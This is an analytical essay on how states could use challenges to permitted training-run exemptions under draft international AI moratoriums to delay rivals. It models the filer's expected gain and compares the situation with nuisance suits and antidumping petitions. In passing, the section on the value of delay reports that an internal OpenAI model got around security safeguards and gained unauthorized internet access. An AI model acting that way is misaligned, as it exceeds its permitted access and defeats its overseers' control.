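# Strategic use of exemption challenges to slow rival AI programs

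## How a state could contest another state's permitted training run

A moratorium on frontier AI training is an agreement among states to temporarily stop building the most capable AI models. A training run is the computation that produces such a model. During a run, a cluster of chips adjusts the model's internal numbers, often for weeks or months, until its outputs improve. Published drafts of a moratorium cap the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), because officials can count them. The states that sign agree to permit no run above the cap.

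A ceiling on training computation also blocks runs that its designers don't want to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy. The proxy will sometimes be wrong, because a very large run on medical images may yield a system that can only read medical images. Broad limits also deprive their signatories of the technology's benefits, and Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals foresee an end to the restrictions for this reason.

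An exemption permits an individual training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. Both drafts examined below call this a "carveout" and name safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates.

Other states would be unlikely to take such exemptions on trust, because a government could present a general-purpose model as a medical one. They would want the right to challenge an exemption by formally requesting that it be refused, suspended, inspected or revoked. The challenging state is the filer, and the state whose training run it contests is the respondent.

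### From application to challenge

The respondent first applies to an international body, stating what it plans to train, what code and data it will use, and how much computation the run will take. The body may ask for more documents, which delays the run until the developer produces them. Technical officials, a council of states, or both then decide on the application. If the run needs a particular state's consent, that state can delay it at this stage by not responding, without formally refusing. After training starts, monitors follow the run and may order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

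A state can object to another state's training run before it is approved. Once the run has started, it may demand that the run be suspended or that the data center be inspected. If the run is paused for a long time, the challenged state may have to decide whether it is still worth finishing.

How much a challenge delays a training run depends largely on whether it brings a stay, a requirement that the run wait while the deciding body considers the challenge. If the stay is automatic, the challenging state gets a delay on the day it files, however weak its case. Otherwise, it must first persuade the deciding body to order a stay.

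### Why motive is hard to read

A strategic challenge is one that a state files mainly to delay or burden a rival, whatever the merits. The incentive to file one is clear when two countries' best models are only months apart, but it is harder to prove that a state acted on it.

Suppose State A applies to train a drug-discovery model at five times the ceiling. Experts in State B notice that the training data include a lot of general scientific text and computer code, and they worry that the result will be a capable general model. State B's companies also trail State A's. State B files a challenge. The document would read the same whether State B's ministers cared about the data, the companies or both, and the ministers may well disagree about why they signed it. The ruling would not establish State B's motive either, because a state can lose a case it believed in or be right about the danger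 even if it wanted only delay.

Officials already combine safety and competitive motives in public. After the US-Chinese summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone who holds that view and objects to a Chinese training run is sincere about the danger, but the objection also protects the American lead.

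Finke raises a related worry that an actor may spend resources to keep an agreement's limits in place even after safe and beneficial development has become possible. The paper is about how agreements end and doesn't discuss exemptions, but the same incentive applies because blocking an exemption keeps the limit in place for one run. Finke suggests looking for conditions that track the true level of risk even when interested parties try to influence them. The equivalent for exemptions would be a procedure that gives tolerable results even when nobody can tell why a state filed a challenge.

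### The November 2025 MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff argue that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as well as further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Other runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need no permission.

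These thresholds are low by industry standards. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in about two years. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took around 3 × 10^24, three times the ceiling. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites a 2025 estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25. Anyone training at that scale again would need an exemption, and many smaller projects would need approval.

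Very few states control approvals. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work, and each Council member can veto the Body's decisions.

For a run in the middle band, the state reports the training code, the training data and an estimate of the computation to the technical body before the run begins. The technical body may request further documentation, and it may refuse the run if its staff do not get sufficient access to the data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must also both approve the run in writing before training may start, and "either may withhold approval or require modifications." The inspectors have to check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, but the article does not limit them to that ground, require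 them to give reasons or set a deadline for their decision. An inspector can therefore hold up a run by not signing, much as a stay would, even if no one has brought a formal case.

The technical body may authorize exemptions above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling for activities that the Director-General considers safe, but any Council member may veto the authorization. The article on the Council sets no deadline for a veto. A run above the ceiling is also above 10^22 FLOP, so on a literal reading it also needs the two inspectors' signatures. The technical body can grant some activities in the middle band a presumption of approval, but that presumption does not clearly bind the two governments' inspectors.

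Once a run is under way, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrisome capabilities or behavior. The pause lasts until the body judges that the run can safely continue. The body passes what it learns about declared runs, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. This information helps each government spot real violations, and it also gives each plenty of material for objecting to a competitor's work.

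Challenge inspections, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, are harder to obtain. Any party may request one on "credible information about dangerous AI activities", but the Council must approve it by consensus. The inspected state then has 24 hours to open the site, and in that time others may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must accept the inspectors. No state has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

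With only the United States and China on the Council, the consensus rule lets each country block inspections of its own sites. This protects each from harassment by the other, but it also lets either block an inspection based on well-founded suspicion. Other countries have no such protection, since the two can agree to inspect a site in a third state without its government's consent.

A respondent that suspects obstruction can use the article on disputes. It notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that fails, the matter goes to the Council. But if the obstructing state is the United States or China, it can use its seat on the Council to block a consensus against itself. It can also point out that it has violated nothing, because the training article expressly allows its inspector to withhold approval.

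The articles on training, inspections and disputes set no penalty for an unfounded objection, even one that blocks a harmless run. The agreement does provide for sanctions when states misuse "protective actions", which can go as far as sabotage and military strikes against a state or other actor that is trying to build superintelligence. The Council reviews each action, and a state may face sanctions if its action turns out to have been unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

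Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. For someone who accepts their estimate of the danger, delaying many harmless runs is far better than letting one disastrous run through, which is an argument for leaving things this way even if some challenges are strategic. But delays can also threaten the agreement. Parties may withdraw on 12 months' notice, and Finke warns that an agreement that leaves its members too little sovereignty makes violations more likely. If a rival holds up a government's permitted medical research for a year, that government has a reason to cheat or leave, which would do much more harm than the delay of one model.

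### The earlier treaty draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and describe many of the numbers as guesses. It sets the same ceilings on training as the later MIRI text, but its institutions differ considerably.

An International Superintelligence Agency runs the treaty under an Executive Council of 15 states. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and elected members hold the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and the permanent members have no veto.

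Under *Article IV* of this draft, a state reports a run in the middle band to the agency and waits for approval, which is automatic if the agency has not responded after 30 days. No foreign government has to approve the run. The process is vulnerable to delay because the agency can extend its review without limit by giving notice that it needs more time, though a party may appeal an excessive delay to the Director or the Council. A rival that wanted to hold up such a run would have to influence the agency's staff. It might not learn of the run in time, because the agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

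Under the treaty draft, an exemption above the ceiling needs a two-thirds vote of the Council. That means ten votes if all 15 seats are counted, so six members can block an exemption by opposing it or staying away. A run below the ceiling can proceed if the agency does not respond. The MIRI draft reverses both defaults. An exemption stands unless a Council member vetoes it, and a run below the ceiling cannot begin until both inspectors have signed.

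The treaty draft makes inspections easier to impose. They need only a majority of the Council, so eight votes out of 15 would open a site over the objections of the state that owns it. The limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country, the 24 hours for access and the deadlines for answering a complaint are the same. The inspected state still has a say in who the inspectors are, which gives it some room to stall. This draft, too, sets no penalty for an unfounded request.

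### Who can cause delay, and at what price

| | MIRI draft, November 2025 | Earlier treaty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The US or Chinese inspector, by not signing | The agency, by extending its 30-day review |
| Exemption above 10^24 FLOP | Either Council member, by veto | Six of 15 Council members |
| Challenge inspection | Both Council members must agree | Majority of the Council |
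| Complaint about delay | Goes to a Council that decides by consensus | Goes to the Director, or to a Council that decides by majority |
| Penalty for an unfounded objection | None | None |

Under both drafts, a state pays no fee to file a challenge and owes no compensation if its objection proves groundless. It also needs little evidence. An inspection requires "credible information", and the drafts specify no evidence for refusing to sign or voting against an exemption.

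The drafts differ in how many other states a challenger needs. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each act alone. A third country can raise a concern or ask for an inspection, but it cannot stop a run by itself, and its own developers need both powers' signatures. Under the treaty draft, a state needs five partners on the Council to block an exemption and seven to get an inspection. Because partners ask questions and expect favors in return, the vote is a rough filter against weak cases. However, a great power with many dependent states might get the votes easily, and a bloc of competitors might supply them for reasons of their own.

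A state that files a strategic challenge still risks informal penalties, such as a damaged reputation or retaliation. Finke assumes a setting in which no signatory can physically halt another's AI development, and expects fear of reputational damage to be the main reason states keep to an agreement. That fear would restrain a state only if other governments could tell that its challenge was strategic, which is doubtful when motives are mixed. Governments can retaliate without such proof. Under the MIRI draft, each of the two powers needs the other's signature for every monitored run, so a government that withholds its signature may have its own next application held up.

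### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI training exists, and neither draft has become the basis of a negotiation. MIRI expects states to approach such a limit in stages. The United States and China would first make joint commitments and share some information, then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and later negotiate limits that each could verify.

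The United States and China have taken a few early steps. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working groups. By November, the plan was to use the dialogue to share testing methods and provide a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

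Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The meeting also showed that a training limit is far off. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The two presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariffs.

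British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on November 30 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use a wider forum, the G20, to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but the plan does not list a ceiling on training runs.

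## What a rival's delay is worth to the state that files

A state may challenge a rival's exemption to win the ruling or to benefit from the proceeding itself, for example because it delays the rival's training run. Economists have modeled filers with the second motive since the 1980s, mainly in antitrust and civil litigation, and their work helps explain why a government might bring a case it expects to lose.

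### Raising a rival's costs

A company can drive out a competitor by selling below cost, which economists call predatory pricing, but it loses money on its own sales until the competitor gives up. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method, which is to increase the competitor's costs. A competitor with higher costs quickly produces less, so the company can raise its price or take market share right away, and it profits even if the competitor stays in business. A mandatory product standard, for example, can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the company behind it. Because the company gives up no short-run profit, its threat to use such methods is also more believable than a threat to start a price war.

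Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's original output, it raises the market price by more than it raises that firm's average cost. In symbols, the condition is

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε_s))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the competitors' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers' demand and the competitors' supply respond to price. With σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, the right-hand side is 0.5. A rule that adds $10 to the competitors' marginal cost then raises the price by about $5, and the dominant firm profits if the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost.

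A challenge to an exemption has similarly lopsided costs. The filer pays for a legal brief and some technical analysis, while the respondent may have to delay an entire project. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Governments mostly want AI for more than selling it, and a stay adds a one-off cost to a project rather than raising the cost of each unit. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends the traditional analysis of variable costs to fixed costs. This is closer to the case of a training run, which a developer has to pay for before the model has any users.

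### Cases that pay although they would lose

A weak private lawsuit can be profitable. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) describes a plaintiff who demands $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of winning at trial. Filing costs the plaintiff $25, and a trial would cost another $100. The expected award is $10, so the plaintiff would never go to trial, and the defendant knows it. But a defendant who ignores the claim loses the full $1,000 by default, and one who answers it spends $200 on a defense. The defendant is therefore better off accepting any settlement below $200. A plaintiff who settles for $180 keeps $155 after the filing cost.

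In this model, a hopeless claim is worth filing if filing costs less than the defense and the defense costs less than the sum at stake. This changes if the loser pays both sides' costs. The defendant can then defend for free, because the plaintiff will withdraw and owe the $200 defense cost, so nobody files a claim they would not take to trial. The rule can also encourage plaintiffs who are very likely to win, since they expect to recover their own costs.

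An exemption procedure could give a filer the same leverage. A respondent would have to assemble code, data records and experts to answer a challenge, and would presumably lose its exemption if it did not answer. The filer could then offer to drop its objection in return for a lower tariff or access to the finished model.

However, the respondent would be in a worse position than Rosenberg and Shavell's defendant. Their plaintiff gets nothing if the defendant refuses to settle, because the defendant spends the $200 on its own lawyers. A state that competes with the respondent benefits from the delay itself, so the respondent could not make the challenge unprofitable by refusing to settle.

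In many lawsuits, the defendant can wait at little expense until the plaintiff has to spend money. *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (Bebchuk, 1987) shows that even then, a plaintiff with a weak claim may get an offer if the defendant cannot tell whether the plaintiff would go to trial. The defendant has to weigh the cost of a possible trial against the chance of paying a plaintiff who would have dropped the case.

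In an invented example, genuine plaintiffs would net between $0 and $1,000 from a trial, with every amount equally likely, and the two sides' trial costs total $250. If all plaintiffs are genuine, Bebchuk's equations give the defendant's best offer as $250, which a quarter of them accept. If a tenth of all plaintiffs are bluffing, the best offer falls to about $139, and only 14 percent of the genuine plaintiffs accept. Once a fifth are bluffing, the defendant offers nothing.

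Strategic challenges could hurt states with real safety concerns. A government that believes many challenges are bluffs will offer fewer concessions, such as an extra safety test, to a state that has found a real problem. More disputes would then go to a full decision, which takes longer. Bebchuk suggests that rules revealing the plaintiff's private information, such as pretrial discovery, make bluffing harder in lawsuits.

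Governments may also file more cheaply than most private plaintiffs. In later work on nuisance suits, Rasmusen notes that a case costs a plaintiff little extra if its lawyers are already on salary, but only if they have no other use for their time. A large state employs lawyers, diplomats and AI evaluators year-round, so the main drawback of a challenge may be that they have to put aside other work.

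### A model of the filer's gain

The following formula combines these ideas for a state that is deciding whether to challenge an exemption:

G = a[vT + pW − (1 − p)(S + qF)] − c − R

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| G | The filer's expected gain | $345 million |
| a | Chance that the challenge passes an early screen for weak cases | 1 |
| v | Value to the filer of one day's delay | $5 million |
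| T | Days of delay | 60 |
| p | Chance that the filer wins | 0.1 |
| W | Value of winning, over and above the delay | $500 million |
| S | Sum the filer owes the respondent if it loses | 0 |
| q | Chance that the deciding body finds a losing challenge abusive | No effect while F is 0 |
| F | Penalty for an abusive challenge | 0 |
| c | Cost of filing | $5 million |
| R | Expected cost of retaliation | 0 |

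The terms in square brackets apply only if the challenge passes the screen. The filer then gains vT whether it wins or loses. If it wins, which happens with probability p, it also gains W. If it loses, it owes S, plus F if the deciding body finds the challenge abusive. The filer bears c and R even if the screen stops the case.

The running example uses invented figures. State B challenges an exemption that State A has received, and the run must wait 60 days for a decision. State B has only a 10 percent chance of winning. There is no screen, and a losing filer owes nothing, as in the two draft agreements described earlier. For simplicity, State A does not retaliate. The calculation is

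G = 1 × [$5m × 60 + 0.1 × $500m − 0] − $5m − 0 = $345m

The delay alone accounts for $300 million of this gain. The chance of winning adds $50 million, and filing costs $5 million. If State B had no chance of winning, it would still expect to gain $295 million, and the first day of delay would repay the cost of filing.

If its challenge caused no delay, State B would expect to gain $45 million and would need a 1 percent chance of winning to break even. A procedure with no stay would therefore discourage hopeless challenges but still attract some weak ones if winning were worth a lot.

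The value of a day of delay is the hardest figure to estimate, but it has little effect on the decision to file. Even with no chance of winning, State B breaks even on a 60-day stay if each day is worth about $83,000, a sixtieth of the figure in the example. A higher estimate matters more for deciding how large a deterrent has to be.

The model treats every day of delay as equally valuable, which is unlikely to be true. A delay that pushes a release past a competitor's launch may matter much more than another week after that. A respondent could also avoid most of the delay from a stay by applying two months early, if it had already settled the code and data it must declare. The value of a day also varies by filer, since a country with no advanced AI developer gains little from slowing another country's developer, unless it files as a favor to an ally.

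### What a few weeks are worth in the AI race

A day of a rival's delay has no market price, but AI companies sometimes say how much a delay matters to them. At the end of November 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The stay in the running example is over two weeks longer than Anthropic's delay.

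In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the delay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He gives no dollar figure, and he had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice, since he was asking Congress to slow down the whole industry. Anthropic also chose this delay voluntarily, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and evidently thought this was worth more than the ground it might lose.

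OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. This suggests that a delay of weeks matters to the companies, but a foreign government cannot infer from it how much it would gain by imposing one.

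For governments, the gap between American and Chinese models is a better guide, though estimates of it vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan put the lag at "several months or more." A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the lag for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four months in September. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed," with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March.

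Analysts disagree partly because they measure the gap differently. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in jumps and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a lagging model with the nearest leading model above or below it will overestimate or underestimate the gap, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' results.

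The gap also depends on which ability is measured. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) presented tests that British and American government institutes ran on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government that cares most about cyberattacks would see a much larger American lead than one that looks at general benchmarks.

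A 60-day delay is a little over a quarter of a seven-month lead and about half of a four-month lead. If the two countries are level, it could decide which one is ahead. The delay would cut the lead by these fractions only if the delayed run were the leader's only source of progress. That isn't the case today, because a laboratory can improve its models in other ways while it waits. It would be closer to true under a moratorium, when exempted runs might be the only large ones. But the filing state would need exemptions for its large runs too, so it could catch up during the delay only if it had a run of its own under way.

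It also matters whether governments care about the size of a lead or about who holds it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If governments care mainly about first place, taking 60 days off a seven-month lead gains China very little, and it would need about four such delays to draw level. That would encourage repeated challenges. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, which implies that it could stay ahead after one challenge. If instead every week of advantage has military or commercial value, even a single delay is worth seeking.

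### What the delayed run costs

Chip rental prices give a firmer figure, but they measure the respondent's loss, which may be very different from the filer's gain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip cost $2.74 in mid-October, according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

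An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format. To estimate the cost of well-known models, Scher and colleagues assume that FP8 training uses half of a chip's capacity. On that assumption, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in both drafts, takes about 280,000 chip-hours and costs about $760,000 at the transaction price or $980,000 at the advertised one. The table covers larger runs at the transaction price, on the assumption that each is meant to last 60 days.

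| Size of run | H100 chip-hours | Rent for the run | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the ceiling) | 280,000 | $760,000 | $13,000 |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 million | $3.8 million | $63,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | $76 million | $1.3 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 280 million | $760 million | $13 million |

If the chips sit idle through a 60-day stay, the respondent wastes as much on rent as the run costs. The figures exclude staff, data and earlier trial runs, so the full cost of a delay would be higher.

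Wasting the rival's money would be a poor reason to challenge a run near the ceiling. A 60-day delay to the hypothetical drug-discovery model described earlier, at five times the ceiling, would waste $3.8 million in rent, less than the $5 million State B spends on its challenge in the running example. State B would have to idle about 76,000 H100s to waste $5 million a day in rent. A filer that values delaying a small run that highly must care about what the model can do or earn.

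When the ceiling on training compute is low, most of the value of delaying a rival comes from challenging its exemptions. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI. With 2025 methods, a new general-purpose model trained at the ceiling would probably be weaker than these two. A competitor could also train a model like it for less than $1 million. Delaying such a run therefore gains the filer little, even if an inspector can do it simply by not signing a form.

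A state that wants a better model than its rivals have would need an exemption, and few states might hold one at any time. Challenging a rival's exemption could keep that rival's models at their current level until the challenge ends. If the ceiling were higher, at 10^27 FLOP, states could compete mostly below it, and a challenge to one exemption would matter less.

This contrast may fade. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement takes effect, better algorithms and data will have made models trained at the ceiling more capable, potentially much more so. Permitted runs would then be more valuable, and so would delaying them. Their draft also restricts research on better algorithms, and those restrictions would slow these gains if they held.

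### Limits of the estimate

A respondent could use idle chips to run existing models for customers, or rent them out. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes developers already renting out theirs. In November, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. The respondent would therefore lose less than the table suggests, although a moratorium might also free so many chips that tenants were hard to find. None of this gives the respondent its model any sooner, so the filer's gain from the delay could stay the same.

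Rents are also an unreliable guide to what computing time is worth to its users. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that chip rents and the prices of AI tokens, the units of text that customers pay for, moved in opposite directions during 2026. An analyst who valued a day of delay by lost sales could get a different answer from one who used rents, and they might even disagree about whether that value was rising or falling.

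The formula has no separate term for secrets, which either side can lose in a challenge. To support its challenge, the filer may have to show how it learned about the respondent's code or data, and the respondent could then find the spy or close the leak. For an intelligence agency, that loss could be much greater than the legal fees, and it belongs in c. But the challenge may also expose the respondent's secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who would work alongside laboratory staff, question employees and examine the hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information. If a filer can learn how the respondent trains its models, a challenge may be worth bringing even when it causes no delay.

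Finally, a state may value delay because it fears AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that efforts to keep AI under control lack time more than they lack chips, energy or money. A government that agrees could value each day of delay at $5 million or more for the sake of safety, and the formula would give the same gain if the government wanted only to help its own companies. How a state treats its own runs is better evidence of its motive than a large G, because a government that wants time for safety should be willing to accept similar delays at home.

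## What a filing does before any ruling: antidumping investigations

An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that a foreign company sells abroad below "fair value", which usually means its home price or its cost of production. In the United States, a domestic company, industry group or union starts the process by filing a petition. The Commerce Department decides whether the foreign company is dumping, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports have injured the domestic industry. If both agencies rule for the petitioner, importers pay a duty equal to the dumping margin, which is the gap between the fair value and the import price.

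An antidumping petition, like a challenge to an exemption, lets a company start an official investigation that hurts a competitor before anyone has ruled. Antidumping cases are common enough for economists to measure the harm. By early 2024, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had reported 6,658 investigations since 1995, of which the United States opened 891. China had opened 308 by June 2025, according to the WTO's *Anti-dumping Sectoral Distribution of Initiations by Reporting Member*.

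Recent counts of investigations combine antidumping with other trade remedies, such as duties on subsidized imports. WTO members opened an average of 32.3 trade remedy investigations a month in the year to mid-October 2025, down from 37.3 in 2024. The European Commission (2025) reported that the European Union opened 33 in 2024, compared with its usual 12 or so. Law360's *EU Continues Above-Average Pace Probing Trade Practices* describes another busy year in 2025. The WTO (2026) found that new tariffs and other trade restrictions rose sharply in the first half of 2026.

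### How an investigation deters imports

Staiger and Wolak's *Measuring Industry-Specific Protection* (1994), the best-known study of these effects, covers American cases from 1980 to 1985. The Trade Commission then had 45 days to make a preliminary injury ruling, and it relied largely on the petitioner's information. The Commerce Department normally had to make a preliminary finding on dumping within 160 days of the filing. The whole case took 10 to 14 months.

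Petitioners usually won the preliminary rulings. The Trade Commission's preliminary injury ruling favored them for 86 percent of the products under investigation, and the Commerce Department's preliminary decision favored them for 93 percent of the products that then reached it. But only 35 percent of the products that passed the preliminary injury ruling ended up with duties. Petitioners withdrew their petitions on 42 percent, and the agencies rejected petitions on 21 percent. For the other 2 percent, the foreign companies signed suspension agreements, promising to stop dumping in return for an end to the investigation.

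Once the Commerce Department makes a preliminary finding of dumping, importers have to put up cash or a bond to cover the estimated duty. If the petitioner wins, the duty normally applies to everything imported since the preliminary finding. The final amount depends on the prices of those shipments, so an importer cannot be sure what the goods will cost. The exporter can reduce the duty by raising its price immediately, but doing so also loses it sales. In a 1990 case against Asian sweater makers, the preliminary finding came just as American retailers were about to order for the fall, and industry officials told the New York Times that some retailers might switch to domestic suppliers.

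The foreign company also has to pay for a defense. If it does not supply usable data on its prices and costs, the Commerce Department may rely on the petitioner's figures. *Working the System* (Blonigen 2004) estimates that using substitute information adds about 30 percentage points to the dumping margin, or about 64 points if officials conclude that the company deliberately withheld data. The average margin in the paper's sample was 43.5 percent, so ignoring the case is expensive, as it was for the defendant in Rosenberg and Shavell's model.

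### Measuring the harm before the ruling

Staiger and Wolak wanted to separate the effect of the investigation from the effect of the duties. They followed 338 manufacturing industries for six years. In the working-paper version of their study, they counted filings in only 122 of the 2,028 combinations of industry and year.

Import figures were available only by year and for broad industries, while a petition covers narrow product categories and an investigation can start in any month. The economists therefore calculated how much of each year every product category had spent in each stage of a case. They estimated filings, imports and domestic output together, because an industry that is losing sales to imports is more likely to file. Their model also accounts for the fact that some industries may be more inclined to file for reasons that the data do not show.

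In the basic version of the model, imports rose slightly after a petition, presumably because importers stocked up before they had to post deposits. They fell sharply after a preliminary finding of dumping, to about the level they would reach under duties. The table gives the estimated change in annual imports for one product category, in millions of 1972 dollars. It also separates the estimates for two kinds of filers, which the next part explains.

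| Stage of the case | All industries | Outcome filers | Process filers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After filing | +8.5 | +12.6 | −32.6 |
| After a preliminary finding of dumping | −25.4 | −36.0 | −35.8 |
| After duties | −25.0 | −24.7 | −14.9 |

If a case lasts 12 months and the preliminary finding comes after five, the small rise and later fall in imports add up to a net loss of about $11 million across all industries during the investigation. Duties from the first day would have cut imports by $25 million. From these figures, Staiger and Wolak conclude that an investigation gives the petitioner roughly half the protection that duties would have given over the same period.

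The result applies to cases that get a preliminary finding of dumping, and nearly all of the protection comes after that finding. Over the whole economy, the investigations reduced total imports by 0.26 percent over the six years, while duties and suspension agreements reduced them by 4.37 percent, partly because these remedies last longer.

Other economists questioned how precisely the method could measure these effects. At the conference where Staiger and Wolak presented the study, Robert Crandall suggested that foreign companies might ship more when they expect a petition, in which case part of the later drop would be a return to normal. Leonard Waverman objected that the model assumes the same dollar effect for cars and raspberries. In *The Economic Effects of Withdrawn Antidumping Investigations*, Taylor (2001) considers annual data a weak basis for studying a process that takes less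 than a year. Taylor also points out that import value can rise or fall when prices go up and quantities go down, so measuring value may hide a real effect.

Studies with more detailed data disagree about how common the effect is. According to Taylor's review, Krupp and Pollard (1996) found that most of the chemical industry investigations they examined affected imports, but Harrison (1991) found no consistent effect on import prices across 41 product categories. The US Trade Commission found that import quantities fell significantly during the investigation in three of eight cases that ended in duties. Hartigan and colleagues (1989) found that the share prices of companies likely to benefit rose during investigations, even when no duties followed.

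### Filers who want the process

Staiger and Wolak call a company an outcome filer if it petitions to win duties or a suspension agreement. A process filer petitions for the effects of the investigation itself.

Staiger and Wolak explain that even a hopeless petition can affect imports because foreign companies can strengthen a weak case by their own behavior. If they cut prices and take market share during the investigation, the Trade Commission is more likely to find that they injured the domestic industry, so they keep their prices up. *Differences in the Uses and Effects of Antidumping Law across Import Sources* (Staiger and Wolak, 1996) describes the petition as making the threat of a duty credible, so that the duty itself never has to follow.

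This theory predicts that outcome filers will petition when they can show injury, for example because imports have a large market share. Process filers should petition when their factories have a lot of spare capacity, because a price war is most likely then. Imports should fall as soon as a process filer petitions. When an outcome filer petitions, they should fall only after the preliminary finding.

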